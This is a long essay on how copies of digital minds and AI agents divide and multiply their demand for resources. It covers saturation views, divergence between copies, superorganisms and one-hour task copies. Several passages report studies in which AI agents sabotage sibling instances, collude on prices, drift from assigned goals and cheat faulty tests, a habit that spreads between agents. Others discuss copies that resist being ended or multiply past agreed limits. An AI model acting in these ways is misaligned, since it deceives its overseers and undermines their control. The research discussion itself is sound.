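If further runs of the same mind add nothing, one run satiates it, though it may want a second as a backup. If every run counts in full, the mind wants a limited amount within each life but has no limit on how many lives it wants, because extra resources soon stop improving any single run but can always support another.

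If each run is worth half as much as the one before, the total value is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, which never exceeds 2. Seven runs provide 99% of that limit, so this mind can be satiated with about seven times the resources needed for one life.

Added value can also shrink while the total grows without limit, as on the square-root curve in the first section. A reader of Forethought's newsletter made the same point about logarithms. The total in the third row of the table also has no limit, but it grows almost logarithmically, reaching 14.4 after a million runs and passing 100 only after about 10^43.

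A price on each run would stop it sooner. Suppose the first run is worth 1,000 and each run costs 0.1, as in the theorem's example. The mind whose value halves with each run would pay for 14 runs, and the mind in the third row would pay for 10,000. The mind that counts every run in full would keep paying as long as it could.

*The Saturation View* (Forethought, 2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, who worked on the idea with Christian Tarsney, presents the most developed case for discounting duplicates. On this view, each new experience adds less to the value of a world if many similar ones exist, and the total value from any one kind approaches a limit. A mind's own wishes could follow the same pattern. One argument for the view is that most people offered an extremely long life would probably choose a variety of wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the single best one,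 even if they could never be bored.

MacAskill's follow-up to *The Saturation View* contrasts that view with unification, under which an exact copy of a blissful life adds nothing, but a copy counts in full if a background object is a slightly different shade. Under unification, a mind that wanted as much bliss as possible would therefore still be insatiable, because it could change a shade in each run. Under the Saturation View, two identical blissful lives are much better than one, and near-duplicates get the same discount as exact ones.

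A limit may still be too distant to matter. Forethought illustrates the view with x/(x + 1), the slower of the two bounded curves in the first section, but also considers

x / (1 + x^k)^(1/k),

which, with k at 10, is almost exactly a straight line until halfway to its limit. If a trillion identical runs bring a mind halfway, it needs 99 trillion to reach 99% on the first curve and about 2.5 trillion on the second. Forethought suggests that even the halfway point might take trillions of trillions of trillions. Such a mind would be satiable in principle, but anyone bargaining with it would face the same demands as from a mind that counts every run in full.

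The main argument for counting in full is that if a mind values an experience for its own sake, what exists elsewhere should not change that value. If duplicates are discounted, the mind may have to know how distant aliens live before it can say how much it wants another run. In an infinite universe that already contains endless duplicates of its life, its wish might be completely satisfied before anyone gave it anything. Forethought answers that anyone who values variety has to care how experiences compare with one another, and that very different lives would not affect the discount. For the infinite case, it suggests treating each further run as an infinitely small improvement. A mind could also restrict its wish to its own lineage, much as one comment on Dai's case restricts identical copy immortality to copies that are fairly close together.

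These discounts don't apply to what a copy wants for itself, such as its own dinner. Pain may be an exception too. A mind might agree that its hundredth identical holiday is worth very little and still want all hundred identical toothaches cured. MacAskill regards very bad worlds as the strongest objection to the Saturation View, because if suffering also saturates, adding more of it to a world that already has a lot makes that world almost no worse.

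## How copies that begin as one agent become many

Copies that run in lockstep are a special case, since most copies soon become different from one another. This *divergence* can multiply what a lineage wants or leave it unchanged, depending on how the copies differ.

### What changes, and in what order

The copies are in different locations from the start, which is enough to separate their self-regarding goals before anything else has changed. Their memories differ moments later, while their skills and attachments take longer to diverge. A copy that spends a year repairing pumps gets good at it and grows fond of its colleagues, while a copy in a hospital learns other skills and makes other friends. After that, the copies' goals may or may not change.

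Emulations are likely to diverge in this order, but one persuasive conversation might change a copy's goals before it has learned any new skill. With AI models, an operator can skip the early steps by giving two instances conflicting goals in their first instructions.

A difference in location does little by itself to make copies differ, as experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) illustrate. Anthropic ran groups of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a code editor, and used the same underlying model for every agent in a group. In one trial, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch of a project. But agents also specialized as they worked. When Anthropic gave 45 agents an identical prompt, a shared forum and 15 software projects to search for security flaws, they built their own tools and learned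 to look for particular types of flaw, though all 45 kept the same goal.

Copies that want the same outcome can develop different skills and still want it. If a thousand copies want a theorem proved, and some become geometers while others become algebraists, one proof still satisfies them all. They may find it sooner, because they are less likely to fail in the same way.

A change in what the copies want is more serious. Suppose a thousand copies want an orchard preserved. If half of them come to care about a meadow across the valley instead, both places need looking after, and the copies' total demand roughly doubles. If that half wants the orchard itself turned into a meadow, no amount of resources will satisfy all the copies.

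Anthropic created a conflict like this by giving instances of one model incompatible instructions, and their shared weights did not stop them from fighting. Three instances were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, without being told about the others. In every model tested, the instances soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work, for example by disabling the others' accounts. Over 120 runs per model, most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

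Copies can also come to want different things because their shared goal was vague. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) imagine two minds that both want to promote communism, until further study reveals that one wants Leninism and the other Maoism. Two copies could diverge in the same way, even though they would have described their goal in the same words when they were copied. There are more ways for this to happen when the goal leaves more details open.

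### How demand grows as caring fades

When goals are self-regarding, only the copies' care for one another can limit their total demand. The formula derived earlier shows that n copies that pool their resources need a total of nS / (1 + c(n − 1)). Suppose the caring weight c starts at 1 and halves in each period after copying. The table gives the total demand as a multiple of S.

| Periods since copying | Caring weight c | 1,000 copies | 1,000,000 copies |
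|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 31 | 32 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 20 | About 1/1,000,000 | 999 | 512,000 |

The halving is an assumption chosen to make the calculation easy. Caring might fade faster, more slowly or in sudden steps, and a period could last a week or a century.

At first, the number of copies hardly affects demand, which doubles each period for both a thousand copies and a million. After five periods, the two groups want almost the same amount, but demand from the larger lineage keeps doubling for longer. Demand reaches about half of nS when c has fallen to 1/n, which takes ten periods for a thousand copies and twenty for a million. Someone who checked on a million copies after five periods would find that they wanted only 32 times as much as one copy, and could easily conclude that the lineage was safely satiable.

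Caring may also stop fading before it reaches zero. If it stops at c = 0.1, a thousand copies will never want more than about 10S. Or caring may survive only within groups. If the thousand copies settle in ten towns, and those in each town pool everything and care nothing for the other towns, the lineage again wants 10S. An estimator would then need to count the towns, because extra copies within a town add only their running costs.

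### Holding copies together

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes several ways to prevent divergence. Its superorganisms are groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Copies in such a group could agree to work for a limited time before a fresh copy of the same saved state replaces each of them. In the halving example, resetting a thousand copies to the saved state after every fifth period would keep their demand from exceeding 31S.

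Resetting copies to a saved state erases whatever they have learned since it was saved. The economist Robin Hanson made this loss one of his main objections in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011). Copies that adapt to different tasks may be impossible to combine into one mind with all their adaptations, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than the best specialist. A lineage can save a new state after training, but it then has to choose which copy's learning to keep.

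Ending copies without replacing them stops divergence and reduces n, but it also ends their work and requires their consent. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that people survive a teletransporter that destroys their body and builds a duplicate elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that they die. He notes that the survey asked about a person's successor, whereas a copy facing deletion may have only siblings. But he thinks a copy might also accept its end for a cause, as a soldier does. Divergence could undermine this consent, because a copy that has come to value its own life above the group has the most reason to break its agreement to be deleted.

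Merging would keep what the copies have learned. Sotala and Valpola describe connecting two brains so that each can eventually access everything the other knows, much as the two halves of one brain do through about 200 to 250 million nerve fibres. They expect connecting emulated brains to be a computer science problem, not a biological one. A connection between neurons in two emulated brains need not differ from a connection within either brain.

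If a thousand copies merge completely into one mind with one set of wants, n returns to 1, and running costs may fall too. If they exchange only memories and skills, the number of separate claims stays the same. Sotala and Valpola suggest that minds might come to share nearly all their knowledge and differ only in their core preferences. Because demand depends on those preferences, such minds would still have separate claims.

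Merging has its own drawbacks. Nobody knows what kind of process would leave the resulting mind sane. The minds would lose their privacy, and one that had promised to keep someone's secret might have to refuse to merge. An enemy could also build a flawed mind to join the group. Merging works least well for copies that have diverged most, because minds that want incompatible things have good reason not to merge, and combining their preferences may produce new ones that neither expected.

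Testing can show whether the other methods are working. Shulman suggests exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the emulation's software. One thorough examination of a saved state would cover every copy at the moment it starts from that state, but would reveal less about a copy that has been running for a year. Hanson expects that finding and removing divergent values in large systems might be very expensive. He also doubts that a mind's values can easily be separated from the rest of it, in which case any learning might alter them. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that evaluators have no standard criterion for telling goal drift from acceptable adaptation, such as a change of priorities after new intelligence arrives.

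The last method is to make the copies care about one another. Suppose A is about to create B and C, and cares equally about both. Shulman argues that A's preferences are then likely to be best satisfied if B and C care equally about each other, even if A has only ever cared about its own future selves. The egoist in an earlier example, which hoped that its future copy would be generous, could act on that hope by training itself to value its future siblings. It would have to do this before the copying, because once B exists and cares only about itself, B has no reason of its own to become generous.

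Shulman's argument doesn't settle what kind of caring A would choose. Pooled caring would lower the lineage's demand, but caring about each sibling's satisfaction separately would not. A parent who wants every descendant to live comfortably might well prefer the separate kind, so the argument is a good reason to expect lineages that cooperate but a weaker reason to expect lineages that demand little. Hanson also suspects that making minds more loyal would weaken something else, such as mental agility, because genetic and cultural evolution have long fitted human minds for loyal teams.

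### What competition selects for

Shulman expects superorganisms to dominate any unregulated market. Once copying had driven wages down to the cost of running a mind, a lineage that was even modestly more productive could outbid the others for computers, and emulations that cared about themselves and lived on wages could no longer afford to exist. Superorganisms would have several such advantages. They could use very short-lived copies, which the next section discusses. They could also try different kinds of education on thousands or millions of copies, build the next generation from the best and delete the rest.

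Countries that banned these practices might not hold out for long if economies elsewhere were doubling every few weeks. Shulman also imagines a war in which a first strike would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. A society of self-concerned individuals would regard those losses as a disaster, while superorganisms could treat them as routine deletion and make new copies with captured hardware.

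He adds that a lineage with stable shared values could refrain from excess reproduction without being forced to by law. It might do so because fewer copies can be more profitable. Suppose that n copies with a rare skill can each earn 11 − n/100 dollars an hour, and that each costs $1 an hour to run. A thousand copies would each earn $1 an hour, just enough to cover their running costs. With only 500, each would earn $6, and the lineage would make a profit of $2,500 an hour.

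But each copy is tempted to make one more. The 501st copy would bring its maker $4.99 an hour after running costs, while lowering every copy's wage by a cent. The maker would lose one cent on its own wage, and the other 499 copies would lose $4.99 in total. A copy that can keep the newcomer's earnings will hold back only if its caring weight c is about 0.998 or more. If every copy reasons this way with c at 1/2, the lineage grows to 666 copies and its profit falls to about $2,220. At 1/32, which the halving example reaches after five periods, it grows to 968 copies and makes only about $310. The copies will therefore restrain themselves only if they still care about each other almost as much as about themselves, or if they can enforce rules against private copying.

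A lineage that limits its numbers can still be insatiable. In Shulman's account, the limit maximizes profit, which pays for more experiments or other projects. A superorganism that wanted to fill the galaxy with orchards might limit its numbers for the same reason.

Hanson doubts that lineages would act as one on a large scale. He argues that in both biology and human organizations, winners often enforce loyalty and shared values in small groups, but much less in large ones. Values are more alike within one brain than across a species, and within a firm than across a nation. When parts of a large system adapt to local circumstances, their values may change too. If sharing values brought more benefits than it does now, that would be a reason for somewhat larger groups, but it would not lead to one group running the world.

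He also argues that agents with exactly the same values can still coordinate badly, and that property, contracts and trade would secure most of the benefits Shulman describes at lower cost. Before its creation, a copy could agree to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer cover its own costs. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from other lineages, so applying the same rights among copies would add little cost.

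Anthropic's experiments give some support to the claim that similar minds may coordinate badly. When agents shared a job queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. But when Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product and gave them a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even without the channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny. Each agent had its own task, so the results show the effects of thinking alike more than of wanting the same thing.

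The disagreement affects total demand. In Hanson's economy each copy has its own property and contract, so anyone who divides resources faces n claimants, and their total demand may be close to nS if their goals are self-regarding. A superorganism could speak for all its members at once. Hanson's objection is strongest where copies need to learn for years and adapt to different places, because returning them to a saved state would waste so much of that learning, and it is weaker for jobs that take an hour. He does expect workers trained as copies of one emulation to find it somewhat easier to coordinate.

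Selection works against restraint, because copies that want more copies, or don't mind being copied, will tend to become more numerous. Sotala and Valpola note that a human lawyer with a high income may have no children, while an emulation with a high income can immediately buy the hardware for another copy, which would already be an adult and need no upbringing. If the best worker in a profession is a tenth of a percent better than the next and agrees to unlimited copying, employers might all choose copies of that worker, which could then outnumber copies of the runner-up by millions to one. A mind slightly less willing to be copied would be very rare in the population, even if its wants were modest.

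The same selection can happen inside a lineage. Suppose a million copies have agreed not to multiply, but one loses its restraint and begins doubling its line every month. After 20 months its descendants slightly outnumber all the others, and after 30 they make up 99.9% of the population. Regularly resetting every copy to a saved state would prevent this, but if even one copy escaped the resets, the whole lineage could lose its restraint.

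The most successful lineage might consist of copies that are loyal to one another and also want as many copies of themselves as possible. When hardware is scarce and every extra copy lowers wages, restraint may be more profitable, at least for a lineage with no close rival. But if unclaimed energy and matter are available, a lineage that stops at a million copies leaves them to others. Competition therefore gives some reason to expect lineages that act as one agent, but little reason to expect them to be satiable.

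### Measurements of AI agents

No one can yet watch a lineage of emulations diverge, but researchers have measured whether AI agents keep to their assigned goals. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage the investments of an imaginary firm. The instructions told each agent either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and simulated news and emails pushed it toward the other goal. A drift score of 0 meant that the agent invested as it did without such pressure, and a score of 1 meant the greatest possible departure. When the assigned goal was profit and the instructions merely stated it, the models' scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Firmly telling the agents to ignore everything else reduced the drift considerably.

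In a harder version, the agents had to pursue profit for a while in order to reduce emissions later. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after up to 64 rounds, though in the most difficult conditions it was a little slow to sell the wrong ones it already held. Arike and colleagues found suggestive evidence that drift came mainly from agents repeating patterns in their own earlier behaviour, and less from the length of the record.

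Newer models resist the pressure much better, but can pick up drift from other models. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift over 30 rounds in any model tested except GPT-4o mini. But when the other models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, with its whole record in their context, several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across versions of the test. In a simulated emergency room, most models recovered much better. A model with the same weights can therefore keep to an assigned goal with one history and abandon it with another, as one would expect of copies that had had different experiences.

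Drift can also make copies more alike. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row, along with a rule that favoured one value over another. One rule told the agent to save time by skipping a security check, while the code contained comments in favour of security. GPT-5 mini never deliberately broke this rule at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking it in every run. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, the model seldom drifted. If two copies received opposite rules, this kind of drift would make them more alike again by moving them toward a value that both probably acquired in training.

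The largest set of experiments concerns cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six leading models, with methods and predictions fixed in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test and told the agent to report a task it couldn't complete, so an agent could pass the test only by cheating.

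Most of the experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid also placed agents in teams of 4 and 16 that shared a record of earlier submissions. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced the higher rate to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of the single agents who read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who did not read it.

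Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Behavior also varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds where honest agents gave no warnings, and was 12% where they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. As with the copies in the ten towns, these agents became more similar to their neighbours and less similar to agents elsewhere.

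*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that cheating can spread between agents, even from small models to stronger ones. Agents can also pass on beliefs and goals, such as a devotion to whales, but *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that a brief warning in the instructions prevented nearly all of this spread.

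These experiments show that agents with the same weights and instructions can come to behave very differently because of what they have seen, but not that they have come to want different things. In Vaid's experiments, an agent that wanted only to hand in acceptable work might be honest with an empty record and cheat after seeing a cheat accepted, because the record changed its idea of what was acceptable. It might also have learned from the record how to pass an otherwise impossible test. Vaid considers both explanations, neither of which requires a new goal.

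The change also did not last long outside the situation that produced it. When agents who had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose earlier record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. An emulation would keep its memories, so its habits might last longer than those of an AI agent whose conversation ends.

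The goal-drift studies have a similar limit. Arike and colleagues tested only goals that the agents received in their instructions, and recommended further work on goals that models acquire in training. An agent that buys the wrong stocks after 30 rounds has departed from its assignment, but it may never have cared about emissions or profit for their own sake. None of these studies measured how much one instance values a benefit to another, so the halving example has to use an assumed number.

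## Copies made for one task and then ended

A copy that exists for only an hour has little time to diverge, but employers would have a simpler reason to make such copies. They are cheaper than a worker that runs continuously, which spends much of its time tired, distracted, bored or asleep while its computing power still has to be paid for.

Shulman's paper on superorganisms describes how an employer could run an emulation only at its most productive. The employer saves the emulation's state regularly and finds the moment when it was working best, perhaps mid-morning after a good night's sleep. For each short job, the employer starts a copy from that moment and deletes the copy when the job is done, which frees the computer for the next one. If a job requires preparation, such as learning the details of a legal case, the employer can save a new state after this preparation and divide the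 remaining work among short-lived copies. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) imagines an economy that depends on such copies. He calls emulations "ems" and their short-lived copies "spurs". A spur starts at the beginning of a workday and ends or retires by its close. Hanson expects most ems to be spurs, and spurs to do most of the work. Many tasks would take a spur about an hour of its own time. He bases this partly on studies of fatigue, which suggest that mental performance falls by about 0.1% for each minute of work and recovers by about 1% for each minute of rest.

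Hanson estimates that spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three. Much of this saving comes from spurs not needing time off. He expects ordinary ems to work perhaps 12 hours a day, so if they run at the same speed all day, half of their computing power goes on rest and leisure. But a spur's experience is lost when it ends, so nobody gets better at the job.

Some jobs call for a copy whose memories will be lost when it ends. A police spur could read a suspect's private files, report only whether they showed a crime, and then end without telling anyone what else it had seen. Hanson expects similar uses in auditing and counselling. Storing such a copy, or merging its memories into another mind, would defeat the purpose of making it.

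Some AI systems already divide their work in a similar way. An agent that receives a request starts several sub-agents, and each does one part, reports back and ends. EdgePlane's *Ephemeral Task Agents*, the documentation for a tool that coordinates AI agents, describes a simple version in which the software starts a short-lived agent for each task. Otherwise, whoever sends the task would have to interrupt a busy agent and clutter its conversation, or leave a note and hope that the operator noticed. Like Shulman's copy, which starts without fatigue, a new agent doesn't carry over the clutter of earlier work.

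Sub-agents, like other instances of a model, are copies only in a loose sense, and they often begin without the memories of the agent that started them. Ending one may therefore erase less than ending an emulation with a lifetime of memories, although the stored original survives in both cases.

### What happens after the hour

Suppose an employer uses 10,000 one-hour copies a day to check contracts. Together they use as much computation each day as about 417 copies running continuously at human speed. Running them faster doesn't change this figure if, as Hanson expects, the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed. An em running at a thousand times human speed finishes its hour of work in 3.6 seconds and uses about the same total computation.

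Now suppose the employer lets each copy run for a year in retirement after its hour of work. Every day 10,000 more retire, so after a year 3.65 million retired copies are running at any time. A year contains 8,760 hours, so giving a year's retirement to only one copy in 8,760 would double the employer's costs.

The table compares these two policies with some intermediate ones. It measures computing power as the number of copies that could run continuously at human speed.

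| What each copy does after its hour | Computing power in use |
|---|---|
| Ends | 417 |
| Goes into storage | 417, plus space for 3.65 million new files a year |
| Merges into one continuing copy | 418 |
| Runs for a year at a thousandth of human speed | About 4,070 |
| Runs for a year at human speed | About 3.65 million |
| Runs indefinitely at a thousandth of human speed | 417, plus another 3,650 every year |

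Storage would probably be cheap. Hanson thinks ems could afford to save an archive copy of themselves at least every five minutes of their own time, so a copy made to check a contract might leave a dozen files behind anyway. But a file satisfies a copy only if all it wants is to avoid being erased. If it wants to go on living, storage postpones the cost of running it until somebody wakes it. Hanson suggests people might sometimes wake archived ems to offer them new roles, and those who decline could retire or end, as they had agreed beforehand.

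Merging keeps a copy's memories without keeping the copy running, but one mind could not absorb very much. Merging all 10,000 copies would give the continuing copy 417 days of new experience every day, nearly all of it about contracts. Merging is more practical with only a few copies, or when each passes on a summary. A sub-agent's report works like such a summary, since the receiving agent gets the result without the experience of producing it.

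Running slowly satisfies only some wants. A copy that retires at a thousandth of human speed experiences less than nine hours in a calendar year. This may be enough if it wants to see what becomes of the world. If it wants a year of experience, it has to run for a thousand years, which takes as much total computation as one year at human speed. Hanson calls slow retirement very cheap, but adds that upheavals in em civilization would limit how long retirees could expect to last. He expects the whole em era to take only a year or two by human clocks, and in two years a retiree at this speed would experience less than 18 hours.

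Small amounts of computing power also add up when retirement has no end date. At a thousandth of human speed, 10,000 retirees use only as much as ten working copies, but another 10,000 join them every day. After six weeks, the retired contract checkers would use more than the working ones. At a millionth of human speed, this would take 114 years.

### Three views of the ending

Whether a copy has a claim to a longer life depends on whether ending it frustrates something it wants for itself. Many wants lapse when a life ends. For example, a copy that is ended at three o'clock won't be hungry at seven, so it won't need dinner. But a copy may also want to finish a novel or to go on living, and these wants give it a reason to keep existing.

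One view is that ending such a copy is a death. Parfit thought that certain psychological links, which he called relation R, matter in survival. They connect the saved state to every copy made from it, but they do not connect a copy's last minute to anything later. Tomorrow's contract checker will remember everything up to the moment of saving but nothing of the hour that today's copy ran. The cryonics writer R. Michael Perry, who proposes an alternative to Hanson's future in *Cryonics* (2017), finds the expendability of Hanson's spurs especially unsettling. Spurs supposedly do not object to erasure as long as the original survives, although each has briefly functioned as an independent person. Perry would prefer a much smaller population living in comfort on solar energy, and he expects people who no longer age to see that limiting their numbers is in their own interest.

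Shulman, drawing on Hanson's earlier work, offers a second view, comparing the ending to waking up after a night of carousing and remembering none of it. Hanson expects ems to think of a spur as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember. The person who wakes after the party has the same character, plans and friends as before, and is missing only the memory of a few hours. The same is true of the copy that continues after a spur ends.

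Unlike the spur, the drinker wakes up. This difference matters if survival depends on the body or the brain, because the drinker's brain lasts through the night. But if survival depends on psychological links, the difference is hard to find. Suppose the drinker's brain stores nothing after ten o'clock. The person dancing at midnight then has the same links to the person who wakes up as a spur has to its continuing copy. Each pair shares a character and a past up to a certain moment. Someone who thinks survival depends only on such links must accept either that the spur loses little when it ends or that losing all memory of a party is a little like dying.

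A mind may also care less about continuity than about whether someone similar to it survives. *My attitude towards death* (2022) contrasts caring about continuity with identifying with any successor who is psychologically similar enough, even one who is distant in time or space. An hour of reading contracts changes a mind very little, so the continuing copy would almost certainly qualify. In *Imagining yourself as a digital person two sketches*, a fictional digital person called Alice takes a similar attitude. One thing that frightens her about death is that no one like her would be left in the world. A task copy that feared only this could end calmly while other copies survived.

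The comparison with a forgotten evening becomes less convincing as the job gets longer. A copy that works for five years may have married, changed its opinions and learned a language. It loses much more than a few hours when it ends, and the copy that continues may no longer be much like it.

On the third view, the ending may well be a death, but the copy has good reason to accept it. Shulman suggests that a soldier who is willing to die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies can take up her life's projects and commitments. Someone who judges acts by their consequences might also endorse replacing one emulation with another that will do more good. Such a copy may still want to live, but it cares more about the shared aim.

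Copies that hold the second or third view behave the same way when their employer ends them, but the two views have different implications for demand. A copy that holds the second view has no claim to a longer life, while a copy that holds the third has a claim but gives it up on condition that its death serves the aim. That claim returns if the employer abandons the aim or the job turns out to be pointless.

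### Whether consent lasts until the end

Hanson expects that an em will usually agree to the plan before it is copied. He thinks it should be ready to take on any of the resulting roles, because each copy learns only afterwards which one it has. This consent is demanding because the em has to accept that it may be the spur.

The agreement still may not last, mainly because the copy's prospects change when it learns its role. Gradual divergence is unlikely to be the reason, since even if the copies' concern for each other halved every month, it would fall by only about 0.1% in an hour. Before learning its role, the mind can look forward to several futures, and it agrees to give up the short ones because a long one remains. Afterwards, the long future belongs to another copy, and the spur has only its hour. A mind that agreed because it expected to be around tomorrow may therefore change its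 mind in the first minute. If it agreed because somebody like it would be around tomorrow, or because the work was worth dying for, its reason still holds in the last minute.

A mind that was wrong about how its spurs (copies made for one task) feel about being ended would not learn this from experience. The continuing copy remembers agreeing to the plan many times and always being fine afterwards, because it receives no memories of the endings. It could therefore grow more confident in the arrangement even if every spur had been terrified.

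The best evidence would come from interviewing copies near the end of the hour, when they have a real choice about whether to continue. Since they all start from the same saved state and do similar work, interviewing a few hundred might reveal a lot about the rest. Even rare refusals to end would matter. If one contract checker in a hundred asked for another year and got it, 36,500 of them would be running at any time, nearly ninety times the number at work.

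In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) predicted that evolution would lead most uploads (emulations) to value life even when it was hard or short. This would help explain why a mind might agree to make a copy that lives for an hour, since an hour is better than nothing. But it does not explain why the copy would agree to stop, because a creature that values even a short life has a reason to want a longer one.

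Evolution might instead change what minds count as survival. *My attitude towards death* says it is easy to imagine that, in a world with duplication, people would come to care about a copy's survival as they now care about their own. Minds with this attitude could take on far more short jobs, so employers would copy them more often. But selection favours agreeing to the plan and keeping to it, and copies without this attitude might do both because they feared punishment.

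### Would the workers be willing?

In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, the economist Bryan Caplan asks why employers would not mostly copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint, and why they would not threaten ems with hunger, pain or sudden death. Hanson argues that pain is probably not much use in advanced jobs, since employers today rarely use it. Caplan replies that free workers would quit but slaves could not, and that even Stalin's nuclear scientists worked in fear of execution. Caplan (2016) expects a large majority of ems to be effectively slaves, because most people, and therefore their legal systems, would not regard them as human.

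In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson replied that he and Caplan agree competition will select the most productive minds, so the best evidence is the most productive people alive today or in history. He said that the ones he knows are nothing like robots, and that he had consulted dozens of articles on productivity for his book and never come across one that found docile workers or tortured slaves did best in modern jobs. He adds in the book that slavery would bring little profit anyway, because competition would drive wages down almost to the cost of the hardware. But in a further post, *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, Caplan quotes him as saying that he was careful not to claim that ems would not be slaves.

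Hanson has the better evidence about which workers are productive, at least for work that takes judgment. But his evidence comes from people with careers, reputations and futures, and the best surgeon may be a poor candidate for a life that lasts an hour. If only one excellent surgeon in a thousand would accept such a life, employers could still copy that one as often as they liked. Their workers would have an unusual attitude to being ended, even if they were ordinary in every other way.

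Caplan's two objections also lead to opposite conclusions about demand. Naturally docile spurs might want nothing beyond their hour, and employers would not need to threaten them. A threat of death works only on spurs that want to live. If employers rely on that threat, each spur has an unmet want to go on living, and an estimate based on what the spurs ask for will be far too low.

### When a task copy leaves a claim behind

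A copy made for an hour's task adds no demand beyond the resources needed to run it if each thing it wants either will be complete by the end of the hour or does not require that particular copy to continue existing. Suppose a copy that checks contracts wants to do the job well, to be comfortable while it works and to have its old orchard looked after. It needs comfort only for that hour, and one orchard satisfies the whole lineage. It can also want to survive, as long as another copy's survival would satisfy it.

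The same holds for a sub-agent that wants only a high score on its task or the preservation of its weights. (The next section describes tests of how AI models regard their own replacement.)

A copy adds a lasting claim if it wants to continue as itself, whether it wanted this from the start or came to want it during the job. It also adds one if its employer has promised it a retirement, because the employer must keep that promise even if the copy would have ended without complaint. Ending a copy that wants to live frees computing power but leaves that want unsatisfied. If copies have such claims, an estimate of how much would satisfy the lineage should count every copy ever made, a total that grows by 10,000 a day, rather than only the 417 running at any moment.

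Lasting claims to wealth build up in the same way. Suppose every contract checker retires and wants $461 for itself on top of its running costs, like the example mind in the earlier calculations. After a year there are 3.65 million of them. If they care nothing for one another, satisfying them takes about $1.68 billion. If they pool their wealth and each values a dollar that goes to another copy at one cent, about $46,100 is enough. Keeping them all running at human speed still takes 8,760 times as much computing power as their work did.

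## Testing real cases and dividing resources while the count is in doubt

In an example by Arbel and colleagues, set in 2030, someone asks an AI agent to speed up a slow home internet connection, and the agent starts seventeen copies of itself. Some copies measure the network, while others consult a service that runs on another company's model or work with small, cheap agents that examine nearby routers. Three months later the FBI comes to the door because the home has been using its neighbours' networks, one of which belongs to a defence contractor. By then the small agents no longer exist, and nobody will claim the agent that approved the connection. The original and its copies might be one agent, eighteen agents or something in between.

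### Counting by beliefs and desires

Arbel and colleagues want the law to deter AI agents as well as the people who own them, and a penalty deters an agent only if it interferes with that agent's goals. They therefore count agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. On this approach, which draws on John Locke, mental states belong to the same agent if they interact to produce its actions. An agent only has to behave as if it were rationally pursuing a fairly consistent set of goals. It doesn't need a body or consciousness, and it can move between computers.

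By this standard, the eighteen agents are one agent if they pool what they learn and want only a faster connection for the user, but eighteen if each wants to be the one that helps. Instances with different instructions are harder to classify. Arbel and colleagues imagine one instance told to book a flight to Istanbul and another told to book one to Copenhagen. Both might be content with any flight, or each might fight for its own destination, and it would be hard to predict which.

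A wrong count can make a penalty useless. Suppose Anna and Betty are twins, and Anna gets the blame for whatever either does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If instead both twins are happy whenever either gets what she wants, like the pair in the first section, Anna might confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty can carry on, or give Betty all her property before a court can seize it. To deter these twins, a court would have to punish both.

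The main difficulty is finding out what goals an AI has. Researchers can't reliably read them from a model's weights, so they have to rely on behaviour, but Arbel and colleagues point out that agents with different goals can behave alike and agents with the same goal can behave differently. For example, two agents may both probe the neighbours' routers, one to help the user and the other to help a criminal. Two others may share a goal even though one reads settings and the other buys equipment. An agent that lasts a few minutes leaves little behaviour to study, while one that lasts for years may gradually receive new weights, instructions and memories, and it is unclear how much can change before it becomes a different agent.

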